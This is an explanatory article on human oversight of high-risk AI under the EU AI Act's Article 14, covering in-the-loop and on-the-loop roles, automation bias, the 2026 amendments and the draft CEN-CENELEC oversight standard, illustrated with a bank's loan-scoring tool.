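# Human oversight of high-risk AI without a human in the loop: the EU AI Act, ETSI and functional safety

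## Ways a person can watch over an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system while it runs, judge its output and can step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI in all member states, requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not require a person to take part in every decision. This allows some systems to act on their own under looser supervision, though how loose is still an open question. In May 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, suggested that functional safety, the engineering discipline behind emergency shutdowns and fail-safe machines, might provide part of the oversight.

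A bank might use software to score applications for consumer loans. The software reads an applicant's income and payment history and produces a letter that grants or refuses the loan. The bank can run this tool in three ways. In the first, a clerk looks at each result and presses a button before the letter goes out. In the second, the letters go out automatically while a supervisor watches them on a screen and can hold back a letter or halt the tool. In the third, nobody watches the letters go out, but management sets rules in advance, such as no loans above €20,000, and auditors review a sample of the decisions every quarter.

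The usual names for these arrangements are human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. In EU policy, the terms come from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up. The group defined human in the loop as a person being able to intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which it thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human on the loop meant that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human in command meant that people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. The group also proposed that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

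The AI Act took the idea of human oversight from the group's guidelines more than it took the labels. Its recital 27, a paragraph of the preamble that explains the law's purpose, cites the guidelines for the principle that humans should be able to control and oversee an AI system appropriately (quoted in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*). The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are older than the guidelines. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note their long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the difference between them bears on whether a use of force is lawful.

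People use the three terms loosely, partly because of the expert group's own wording. A supervisor who can veto any letter also has the "capability" to intervene in every decision cycle, so the second loan arrangement seems to fit the first definition. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses nearly the same job to illustrate two of the terms. Its example of a human in command is a researcher who reviews an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, then approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. Its example of a human in the loop is a researcher who reviews the system's selection of trial participants.

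### Gate or switch

Baum, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, propose to settle such cases by cause and effect. Their March 2026 paper starts from what they call the default chain, meaning the course a decision process takes when nobody outside it intervenes. For a person H and a decision process P, the two definitions come to this:

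- H is in the loop if P cannot produce an effective decision without a contribution from H.
- H is on the loop if P produces decisions by default without H, but H can intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision, or to change P itself.

Baum and Laux call the first role constitutive and the second corrective. They also compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

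For the loan tool, the test is whether letters still go out when a given person is absent. The clerk is in the loop because the letters pile up without her. The supervisor is on the loop because they still go out without the supervisor. Management and its auditors are also on the loop, since they can change the tool's limits but their absence on any given day stops nothing. This scheme has no separate category for human in command. The rule-setting and auditing it involves count as being on the loop, and the decision whether to have the tool at all falls outside the process being tested.

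A small change of procedure can move a person from one role to the other. Engineers have long ranked automation by level. At level 5 of a well-known scale from 2000, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. This is one of several steps on the scale, but Baum and Laux see it as the point where the human's role changes in kind. Suppose the bank's letters leave at five o'clock if the clerk approves them, and the bank then changes the rule so that they leave at five unless she objects. She still has the same files and the same afternoon to read them. But if she falls ill, every applicant now gets an answer that no person has seen, whereas under the old rule none would have got an answer.

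People on the loop also differ in when they exercise control. A supervisor who can catch a letter before it takes effect has *synchronous* control in Baum and Laux's terms, even if the letters wait some hours for review. Auditors who read the decisions afterwards have *asynchronous* control, because they can no longer stop those decisions but can improve later ones. Managers who set the €20,000 ceiling have *anticipatory* control, since they limit beforehand what the tool may do. Such a rule counts as oversight of a running system, and not just as part of its design, only if it concerns this particular use of the tool and the managers can inspect the results and revise it. A bank that never revisits its lending rules after writing them is not overseeing the tool.

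The value of the two more remote kinds of control depends on the harm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices the EU institutions' handling of personal data, warns against relying on audits of a sample of decisions. The harm may have happened by the time a reviewer finds an error, and people whose files fall outside the sample may never learn of a mistake. This objection is serious for a refused applicant, but weaker where no person could have acted in time anyway. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can correct the braking as it happens, but a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity, perhaps within legal limits. They suspect that this anticipatory control will stay workable for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of their own actions,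 when those agents act too fast and too often for anyone to follow, but they leave that argument for later work.

The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. In the *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A clerk who uses the score to decide on a loan is part of the lending process but not the scoring process, because the score is complete when she receives it. A bank that advertises "a human in the loop" therefore tells us little unless it specifies which decision the human takes part in.

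### The clerk who approves everything

Suppose the clerk gets 300 files in an eight-hour day, about a minute and a half for each, and approves every one. She is still in the loop. Baum and Laux state explicitly that a mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. But the process only requires her to press the button and doesn't use her judgement. If the bank replaced her with a device that pressed it every ninety seconds, the same letters would go out with the same contents.

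This is why the paper defines an overseer separately. A human overseer is someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, who can consciously monitor the system and intervene where necessary, and who thereby substantially reduces the risks that the AI creates. The paper acknowledges that "substantially" is hard to define, since nobody has a ground truth for what is safe enough, but the clerk would not meet the definition under any reading of the word.

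The usual problem for a human overseer is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. This can happen even when operators aren't lazy. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override the program, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

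An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This rate alone does not prove that they followed it without thinking, since careful officers with a good tool might agree with it just as often. The EDPS allows for both readings. Telling them apart would require looking at what officers did when the tool was wrong.

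The distinction has legal consequences. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many lawyers read it as requiring a person in the decision chain. A clerk who only presses the button might satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, and Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect applicants better than a perfunctory clerk in it. That seems right. Their stronger claim, that oversight is *always* an on-the-loop role, follows largely from how they define oversight, and they say they are not explaining the Act's own terms. The EDPS defines oversight more broadly, as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. A clerk in the loop who reads her files would seem to qualify.

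The two roles are less distinct in practice because one person can hold both. A clerk who studies the file and uses her authority to refuse is both part of the decision process and a check on the tool. Baum and Laux see a conflict of interest in this, because she is judging a process she helps to run. They suggest that someone independent should review the overall pattern of decisions.

### Who the law is talking about

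The AI Act assigns duties by role. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as anyone who builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or puts it to use under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The software company that sells the loan tool is its provider, and the bank is its deployer. A bank that builds its own tool and runs it under its own name is both. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left these two definitions unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

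Either role can fall to a "natural or legal person", a phrase the Act uses without explaining. A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is a company or other body that can hold rights and duties of its own. The Act reserves oversight for natural persons, so the bank can be the deployer, but a human being has to do the overseeing. A second program that checks the first does not meet this requirement.

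The Act places its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems, and a system can fall into this class in two ways. The first is through product safety. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the original wording, which covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the product must undergo an outside conformity assessment. The second is through a list of sensitive uses. Point 5(b) of that list, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

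So the loan tool is high-risk even when the clerk makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, treats a score as in scope even if it only supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, or if a credit agency passes it on to somebody else who decides. It excludes tools that only value the collateral.

The 2026 amendment also narrowed the first route. A component now fulfils a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. Recital 7 of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), excludes systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or better performance. The definition does not cover the harm a family can suffer when a loan is wrongly refused.

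### Standards and functional safety

The Act sets general requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Three organisations write European standards: CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, which covers most fields; CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering; and ETSI, which began with telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC work through national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, while companies can join ETSI directly.

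ETSI made its 2025 suggestion about functional safety in a technical report, which carries less weight than a European standard. A European standard normally contains requirements and goes through a formal vote of the national bodies. A technical report may survey a field or suggest an idea, but it contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or breach it.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three bodies has written at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may ignore the standard, but then they have to show by other means that they meet the law, which is usually harder and less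 certain. Recital 2 of the 2026 amending law gives the delayed preparation of standards as one reason why compliance had turned out more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system, or its protective equipment, responding correctly to its inputs. For example, if a sensor detects an arm in the way of a closing lift door, the controller reverses the motor to reopen the door. Reopening is the safety function. The safe state, where the door can no longer crush anyone, is the door open and the lift standing still. A soft rubber edge on the door also protects passengers, but it is not functional safety because it does not sense or respond to anything. Engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they may fail. Nobody watches the door or approves its reopening, but an engineer chose the sensor's settings beforehand and an inspector periodically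 checks that it still works.

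## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the rules on human oversight in five paragraphs. The July 2026 amendment changed none of them, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. Most of the article concerns what the provider must build. The overseers usually work for the deployer, and Article 26 covers how the deployer chooses them.

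### From design duty to stop button

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". A loan tool that sent its letters from a server with no screen, no log and no way to halt it would breach this paragraph, even if the bank employed people to supervise it. Thorough testing before release would not be enough either, because people must be able to oversee the tool while it runs. The article requires "effective" oversight, and the phrase "reasonable oversight" comes from ETSI.

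Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Fundamental rights include non-discrimination and the protection of personal data, according to the annotations in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. A loan tool that turns people down because of their ethnic origin therefore creates a risk that overseers are meant to catch, even though preventing it is not a "safety function" under the Act. The aim applies in particular to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

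Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". They come in two types, and a provider may use either or both:

- measures that the provider builds into the system before selling it, where this is technically feasible;
- measures that the provider identifies before selling the system and that the deployer can carry out.

For the loan tool, a built-in measure might be a ten-minute delay during which a supervisor can hold back a letter. A measure for the bank, as deployer, might be an instruction that a credit officer reread every refusal close to the cut-off score. In both cases the provider has to work out the measure before selling the tool, rather than leave that to the bank.

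Paragraph 4 describes what the overseers must be able to do. The provider has to supply the system in a form that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system informs or recommends decisions that people then take;
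- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first three abilities concern what the overseer knows, and the last two concern what she can do. The abilities depend on each other. The clerk who approves 300 files a day may have a working "refuse" button, which gives her ability (d), but she has little time to notice that the tool has misread somebody's income.

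Ability (b) requires only awareness of automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptured knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, thinks the provision anticipates this failure but cannot prevent it. The study covers only one diagnosis, so the rate may not hold for other tasks, but it gives reason to doubt that a warning in the manual would be enough.

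Ability (e) uses the engineering term "safe state", which the Act does not define. The meaning is fairly clear for a lift door or a robot arm, but less so for the loan tool. Pressing stop prevents further wrong refusals, but it leaves the earlier ones in place and makes every new applicant wait. A halted tool is harmless only if the bank has another way to decide on applications.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, gait or similar features with a reference database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude an airport gate that only compares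 a traveller's face with the photo in the traveller's own passport, because it just confirms a claimed identity, but include a gate that also compares the face with a criminal database.

The two-person check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This wide exception could take the airport gate back out of the rule's scope, along with many of the other systems that people worry about most.

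### Who does the overseeing

Article 14 would achieve little if a bank assigned an untrained intern to oversee a well-designed tool. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority is easy to overlook. The Polish advisers were able to override their tool, but had little real authority to do so because their managers discouraged it.

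The 2026 amendment did not change this duty, but it relaxed a related one. Under the new Article 4, providers and deployers must take measures to support "AI literacy" among their staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent.

Bauer points out that a regulator checking compliance can observe procedure, such as whether the bank named an overseer and paid for a course, but can hardly observe whether that person would catch an error. He also argues that this skill decays when the system is good, because an overseer who rarely sees a mistake gets little practice in spotting one. If he is right, a deployer could follow the required procedures for years while its oversight became less effective.

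According to Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, the provider's measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system responds to its human operator and has built-in operational constraints that it cannot itself override. The system should also include mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. For the biometric check, the recital allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. It also suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record their separate checks.

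The built-in constraints in Recital 73 are the closest the Act's passages on oversight come to functional safety. Examples would be a speed limiter that the driving software cannot switch off, or a hard ceiling on the loans that the bank's tool can grant. But a recital guides how a law is read and creates no duty of its own. Recital 73 also lists the constraints as one of several things the provider should ensure, alongside competent overseers rather than in place of them.

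### Does the Act demand a human in the loop?

Paragraphs 1 to 4 of Article 14 do not require a decision to wait for a person's action. The exception is paragraph 5, under which nobody may act on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it.

The wording supports this in several places. Paragraph 1 is about overseeing a system over a period of use, which differs from approving each output. Paragraph 3 ties the measures to the system's level of autonomy, and so assumes that some high-risk systems act more independently than others. The warning about automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that advise human decision-makers, which implies that the article also covers systems that do not. The article also mentions a stop button, which is useful mainly for a system that would otherwise keep running.

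Paragraph 5 also suggests that the ordinary oversight measures need not include human confirmation before anyone acts on the system's output. It allows no action "unless" two people have confirmed the match, and it introduces this requirement with the words "in addition", as something beyond the ordinary measures. This argument is good but not conclusive, because one could also read the paragraph as adding a second checker to a first one whom the article already presupposes. The article's other phrases make that reading unlikely.

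Commentators who have addressed the point agree. Bauer argues that the article requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. The claim about presence goes a little too far, since ability (a) includes monitoring the system, and somebody has to do that. Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion from their distinction between gates and switches.

### What the drafting history adds

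The lawmakers had a gate among their options from the start. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the idea through the Commission's earlier policy papers. The White Paper on AI of February 2020 gave four examples of oversight:

- the output takes effect only after a person has reviewed and validated it;
- the output takes effect at once, but a person reviews it afterwards and can revise it;
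- a person monitors the system in operation and can intervene in real time or switch it off;
- the designers build in operational limits, so that the system hands over to a human, for instance, when it reaches them.

Only the first of these four forms of oversight puts a person in the loop. The fourth is close to what a safety engineer would propose. In the final Act, Article 14(4) most resembles the second and third, and Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for biometric identification.

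The Commission had taken a stricter position in its 2021 review of the coordinated plan on AI, a non-binding policy paper. It said that AI in law enforcement, migration and asylum should never decide alone and that a human should always make the final decision. Yet the final Act allows EU or national law to set aside the two-person check in almost exactly these areas.

The text of Article 14 also changed between the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the final law. The differences that matter here are these:

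| Subject | Proposal of 2021 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | "fully understand" its capacities and limitations | "properly understand" its "relevant" capacities and limitations |
| Strength of the measures | no express link to autonomy | commensurate with risks, level of autonomy and context of use |
| Stop button | interrupts the system | brings the system to a halt in a safe state |
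| Biometric check | two people verify and confirm | two qualified people do so separately, with exceptions |
| Override | available in any particular situation | unchanged |

The first change made it possible to comply with the article. Nobody, including the developers, fully understands a large neural network, so the original duty, read literally, would have ruled out many of the systems the Act was meant to regulate. The new wording on the stop button allows for the fact that halting is not always safe. For example, a car that stops suddenly in the fast lane endangers its passengers.

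In a draft finished in April 2024, Griesel and Matschak still found it unclear how such intensive requirements could fit an application whose whole economic purpose is to decide autonomously. The final text eases that tension with words such as "commensurate" and "proportionate", but does not specify how much autonomy they allow.

### The counter-reading

The one row of the table that did not change also supports a stricter interpretation. It says overseers must be able to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". That power seems useless unless somebody has the time and information to look at particular cases. On this view, a supervisor of a system that makes 10,000 decisions an hour cannot really use that power, and a provider who wants to comply must slow the system down or put people back into the process.

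Baum and Laux's distinction between three kinds of control helps support this argument, though they do not make it themselves. Only the synchronous kind can change a single decision, so a bank that relied only on audits and preset limits would have trouble explaining how anyone could override the output for a particular applicant.

Article 14 requires that overseers be *able* to override the system's output in any situation. This is less than requiring a human in the loop, because overseers can have that ability and still leave nearly all outputs alone. For example, a bank supervisor who sees borderline loan refusals flagged on a screen, and can open any file and hold any letter, has that ability without approving each refusal. The word "reverse" in the provision also allows for correction afterwards. The bank can withdraw a refusal the next morning and offer the loan, provided that somebody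 notices the mistake.

So the better reading of Article 14 seems to be that a person must be able to reach any case but need not look at them all. On this reading, the bank's clerk at the gate satisfies the article only if she has time to judge, while the supervisor at the screen can satisfy it. Rules plus quarterly audits probably fall short unless applicants also have a quick way to reach someone who can reopen their file.

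This reading works less well where an output is immediate and irreversible, as with the car that brakes by itself in an emergency. AI agents that act faster than people can follow raise the same difficulty in office work. In these cases, what the article requires depends on how one interprets "as appropriate and proportionate". One can argue that a real-time override is not appropriate where it is impossible, and that other measures must then do more. One can equally argue that a system nobody can override in time should not be on the market without a substitute of proven quality. The article supports the first step of both arguments but does not define what would count as a substitute.

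### A different test in data protection law

Even where the AI Act allows a system to decide by itself, Article 22 of the GDPR may prohibit it. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

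Article 22 concerns how an individual decision was made, particularly whether a person had a part in it, while Article 14 concerns whether people can effectively oversee the system. The clerk who approves everything may have a part in each decision without providing effective oversight. Conversely, a bank that sends refusal letters automatically under an excellent supervisor may meet Article 14 but still make solely automated decisions whenever she does not step in.

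The bank has to comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR. The 2026 amendment restates that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from specified provisions such as a new one on using sensitive data to detect bias. After the *SCHUFA* ruling, the bank cannot assume that having a clerk at the end of the process satisfies the GDPR, since the score may itself count as the automated decision. For lending, the practical pressure to put a person in the loop therefore comes more from data protection law than from the AI Act. Data protection law does not create this pressure for a factory press that stops when it senses a hand, because the press makes no decision about anyone based on their personal data.

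### The Commission's guidelines

According to Bauer, the draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 provide that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output. Under the draft, a provider therefore cannot avoid Article 14 by adding such a reviewer and declaring the system low-risk.

The draft's general rule is stricter than this paraphrase suggests. For the listed sensitive uses, the European Commission starts from the system's intended purpose, and human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it cannot change that purpose. The loan tool therefore stays high-risk, and subject to the Act's oversight requirement, however much power the clerk has.

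Human involvement can indirectly affect whether a system is classed as high-risk, because it may help to show that the system's own task falls under the exemption in Article 6(3). A provider can use this exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a finished human activity, detects patterns in past human decisions or prepares for an assessment. A program that sorts school applications by grade level could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not. A system that recommends an outcome in a specific case is not merely preparatory. Systems that profile people never qualify. This excludes the loan tool, which evaluates applicants' economic situation from their personal data.

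The draft also gives a hint of what the European Commission expects from a human check. Under one exemption, a tool that compares finished human decisions with earlier patterns may lead to a changed decision only after "proper human review". The Commission defines this as a meaningful and comprehensive review, in which the reviewer considers the tool's result together with the elements behind the original assessment. The definition does not apply to Article 14, but it would be odd if the Commission later accepted a less thorough review for systems that it regards as more dangerous.

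None of this is final or binding. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation, originally due to close on 23 June 2026, ran until 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

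Guidance on Article 14 seems to be further off. The classification guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and the European Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. The 2026 amendment extended these planned guidelines to the deployer's duties in Article 26, but set no deadline for this part. For now, providers have the text of the article and a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which does not yet provide a presumption of conformity.

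### When the rules start to apply

Article 14 is law but does not yet bind anyone. Its original start dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these dates. It moved them as follows:

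- 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, such as the loan tool;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under the laws in Annex I.

The lawmakers' stated reason was that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39 of the amending law, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date may go on selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A bank could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 loan tool in 2029 without Article 14 applying to the tool. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

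### Products, equivalent protection and machinery

Besides the postponement, the amendment adds Article 2(13), which lets the EU limit how specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including those in Article 14, apply to AI in regulated products. It can do this only if a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the laws on medical devices and lifts, already provides an equivalent or higher level of protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the limitation does not reduce the overall protection under the Act. The rule does not cover systems, such as the loan tool, that are high-risk only because they appear on the list of sensitive uses.

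A manufacturer cannot invoke the rule on its own judgement. The Commission must first adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers the lawmakers have given it. These acts must specify which systems are covered, which requirements are limited and how far. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt them. Unless a delegated act limits it, Article 14 will apply in full from its start date.

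The comparison concerns the level of protection, not how it is achieved. If a product law requires a highly reliable automatic shutdown, a manufacturer could therefore argue that the shutdown protects patients or passengers at least as well as a person with a stop button, and ask the Commission to relax that part of Article 14. It is uncertain whether the Commission would agree, because a shutdown responds to hazards that its designers foresaw, while one purpose of the overseer is to notice "unexpected performance".

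The equivalence rule does not cover machinery, where one might most expect such arguments, because it applies only to Section A of Annex I and the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from there to Section B. Most of the AI Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to products under Section B laws, which also include those on aircraft and motor vehicles. The relevant requirements come through the product laws themselves.

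For machines, the Commission must therefore add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and ensure a consistent level of protection. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards or common specifications for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those adopted under the AI Act.

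The list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect includes the design requirements, quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with authority. A robot maker will have to design its machine so that people can oversee it, but the amending law does not require the Commission to carry over the deployer's duty. Workplace safety law may fill some of this gap. The Commission has yet to decide the wording of the machine-builder's oversight duty, so functional safety engineers have good reason to take part in the drafting.

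## The CEN and CENELEC draft standard on human oversight

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee and override a high-risk system, but the article does not specify how fast they must be able to react or how anyone should check that they can. The European Commission gave the job of settling such details to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does the drafting. The Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022), written when the Act was still a proposal, already included human oversight among its subjects. The two bodies formally accepted the request in May 2023, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the planned robustness standards, and the Commission issued a newer request in 2025, once the Act was law.

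The result so far is prEN 18229-3, a draft of about thirty pages. Little more than its contents page is free to read. Judging from that page, the draft lets the provider choose an oversight arrangement based on a risk assessment, and puts a person in the loop only for remote biometric identification.

### How oversight got its own document

An earlier draft, prEN 18229-1, covered human oversight together with logging and transparency. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the working group reviewed the last objections to this draft on 7 and 9 January 2026. The group then sent it to the Commission, before any public comment. On 18 February, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, still described a single document covering all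 three subjects.

The split became public within weeks. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards body's catalogue, shows a new Part 3 on 11 March titled "Transparency and human oversight". By the end of May, transparency had also been split off. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German project page, gives 29 May as the starting date and lists only "Human oversight" as the subject. Part 1, which now covered only logging, had gone out for comment on 28 May.

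None of these entries gives a reason for the split. My best guess is that the committee may have wanted to keep oversight, the harder subject, from delaying logging, but the evidence is thin. The combined draft was with the Commission shortly before the split, and logging then reached public comment two months before oversight.

Britain issued Part 3 for comment on 30 July 2026 (BSI, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Germany did so on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

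### What remains before the standard counts

At this stage, called the public enquiry, the national standards bodies collect comments and vote. A draft passes only if enough members approve it and those members represent enough of the population. The result for Part 3 does not seem to be public yet.

Normally a second, formal vote follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exception for AI standards, in which the two bodies skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive and deal with the comments in the next version. If this applies to Part 3, a loophole that a reader pointed out in September 2026 may not be closed until the second edition.

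Publication alone does not give the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission submits a published standard's reference to the Official Journal only after reviewing whether the standard accurately reflects the Act.

EN 18286, on quality management, has already been through this process. ETUC reports that the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. CEN and CENELEC still adopted a version in July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

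At that pace, Part 3 would reach the Official Journal around the end of June 2027. The schedule for the logging part suggests a later date. A commercial catalogue, iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists that part for publication on 30 May 2027. If the oversight part still follows two months later, and the Commission again needs three months, citation would come at the end of October 2027. That would leave about a month before Article 14 starts to apply to the loan tool, which is hardly enough time to redesign it.

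### What the public can see

DIN sells the draft from €105.20. The free preview, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), contains the headings and page numbers but none of the clauses. Even less is available while the committee is still drafting, because confidentiality rules cover all ongoing projects. The European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency in this process.

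The finished standard may be easier to get. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) cites a March 2024 judgment in a case about toy safety, in which the EU's Court of Justice required for the first time that a harmonised standard be published in full.

The scope statement is public. The draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector, and it is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It therefore speaks to the loan tool's provider more than to the bank. The main headings are these:

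- **Risk management:** risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, the selection and documentation of measures, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, overload and conflict, and the review of oversight assignments.
- **Types of measure:** retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring.
- **Measures for the deployer:** conditions, limitations on residual risk, and notifications.
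- **The overseers:** awareness of automation bias, testing for it, help with interpreting outputs, and training material.
- **Intervention functions:** disregard, override, reverse, and transition to a safe state.
- **Remote biometric identification:** technical prevention of unreviewed identifications, and the independence and competence of the reviewers.

The draft also has a group of definitions on human oversight, but they are not public. Its risk terms probably match those in the free sample of the logging part, since both belong to the same series and the logging part takes its terms from JTC 21's draft on risk management. In that sample, "harm" includes interference with a person's fundamental rights, whether or not the person is aware of it. If the loan tool turns down an applicant because of her ethnic origin, she has suffered harm in this sense even if she never finds out. An engineer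 would have to treat that possibility as a hazard, like a closing lift door.

As an example of how a provider might work through the first group of headings, suppose the risk scenario is that the loan tool sometimes misreads freelancers' irregular income. If the letters go out after ten minutes and the provider wants to stop wrong refusals before then, the reaction timeframe is ten minutes, and an alert could send doubtful files to a supervisor. If the harm only arises some days later, when the applicant loses the house she wanted to buy, a review every evening might be enough. The provider would also have to consider overload, because a supervisor who gets sixty alerts an hour has one minute for each. This example is a reconstruction from the headings, and the clauses may set conditions that change the result.

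### Does the draft require a human in the loop?

Outside biometrics, the draft probably doesn't require a person to approve outputs before they take effect. Judging by their names, none of the three types of measure requires such approval. Retrospective review corresponds to what Baum and Laux call asynchronous control, and the other two look like forms of on-the-loop supervision. The heading on technical infeasibility also makes sense only if the drafters expect some systems to act before anyone can intervene. The biometric part has its own heading on blocking unreviewed results, which would hardly be needed if the general rules already blocked them.

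In the draft's headings, the selection of measures comes under risk management, after the risk scenarios and the reaction timeframe. When the oversight rules were still part of the combined draft, VDE described human oversight as one of the risk controls that a provider must implement and verify.

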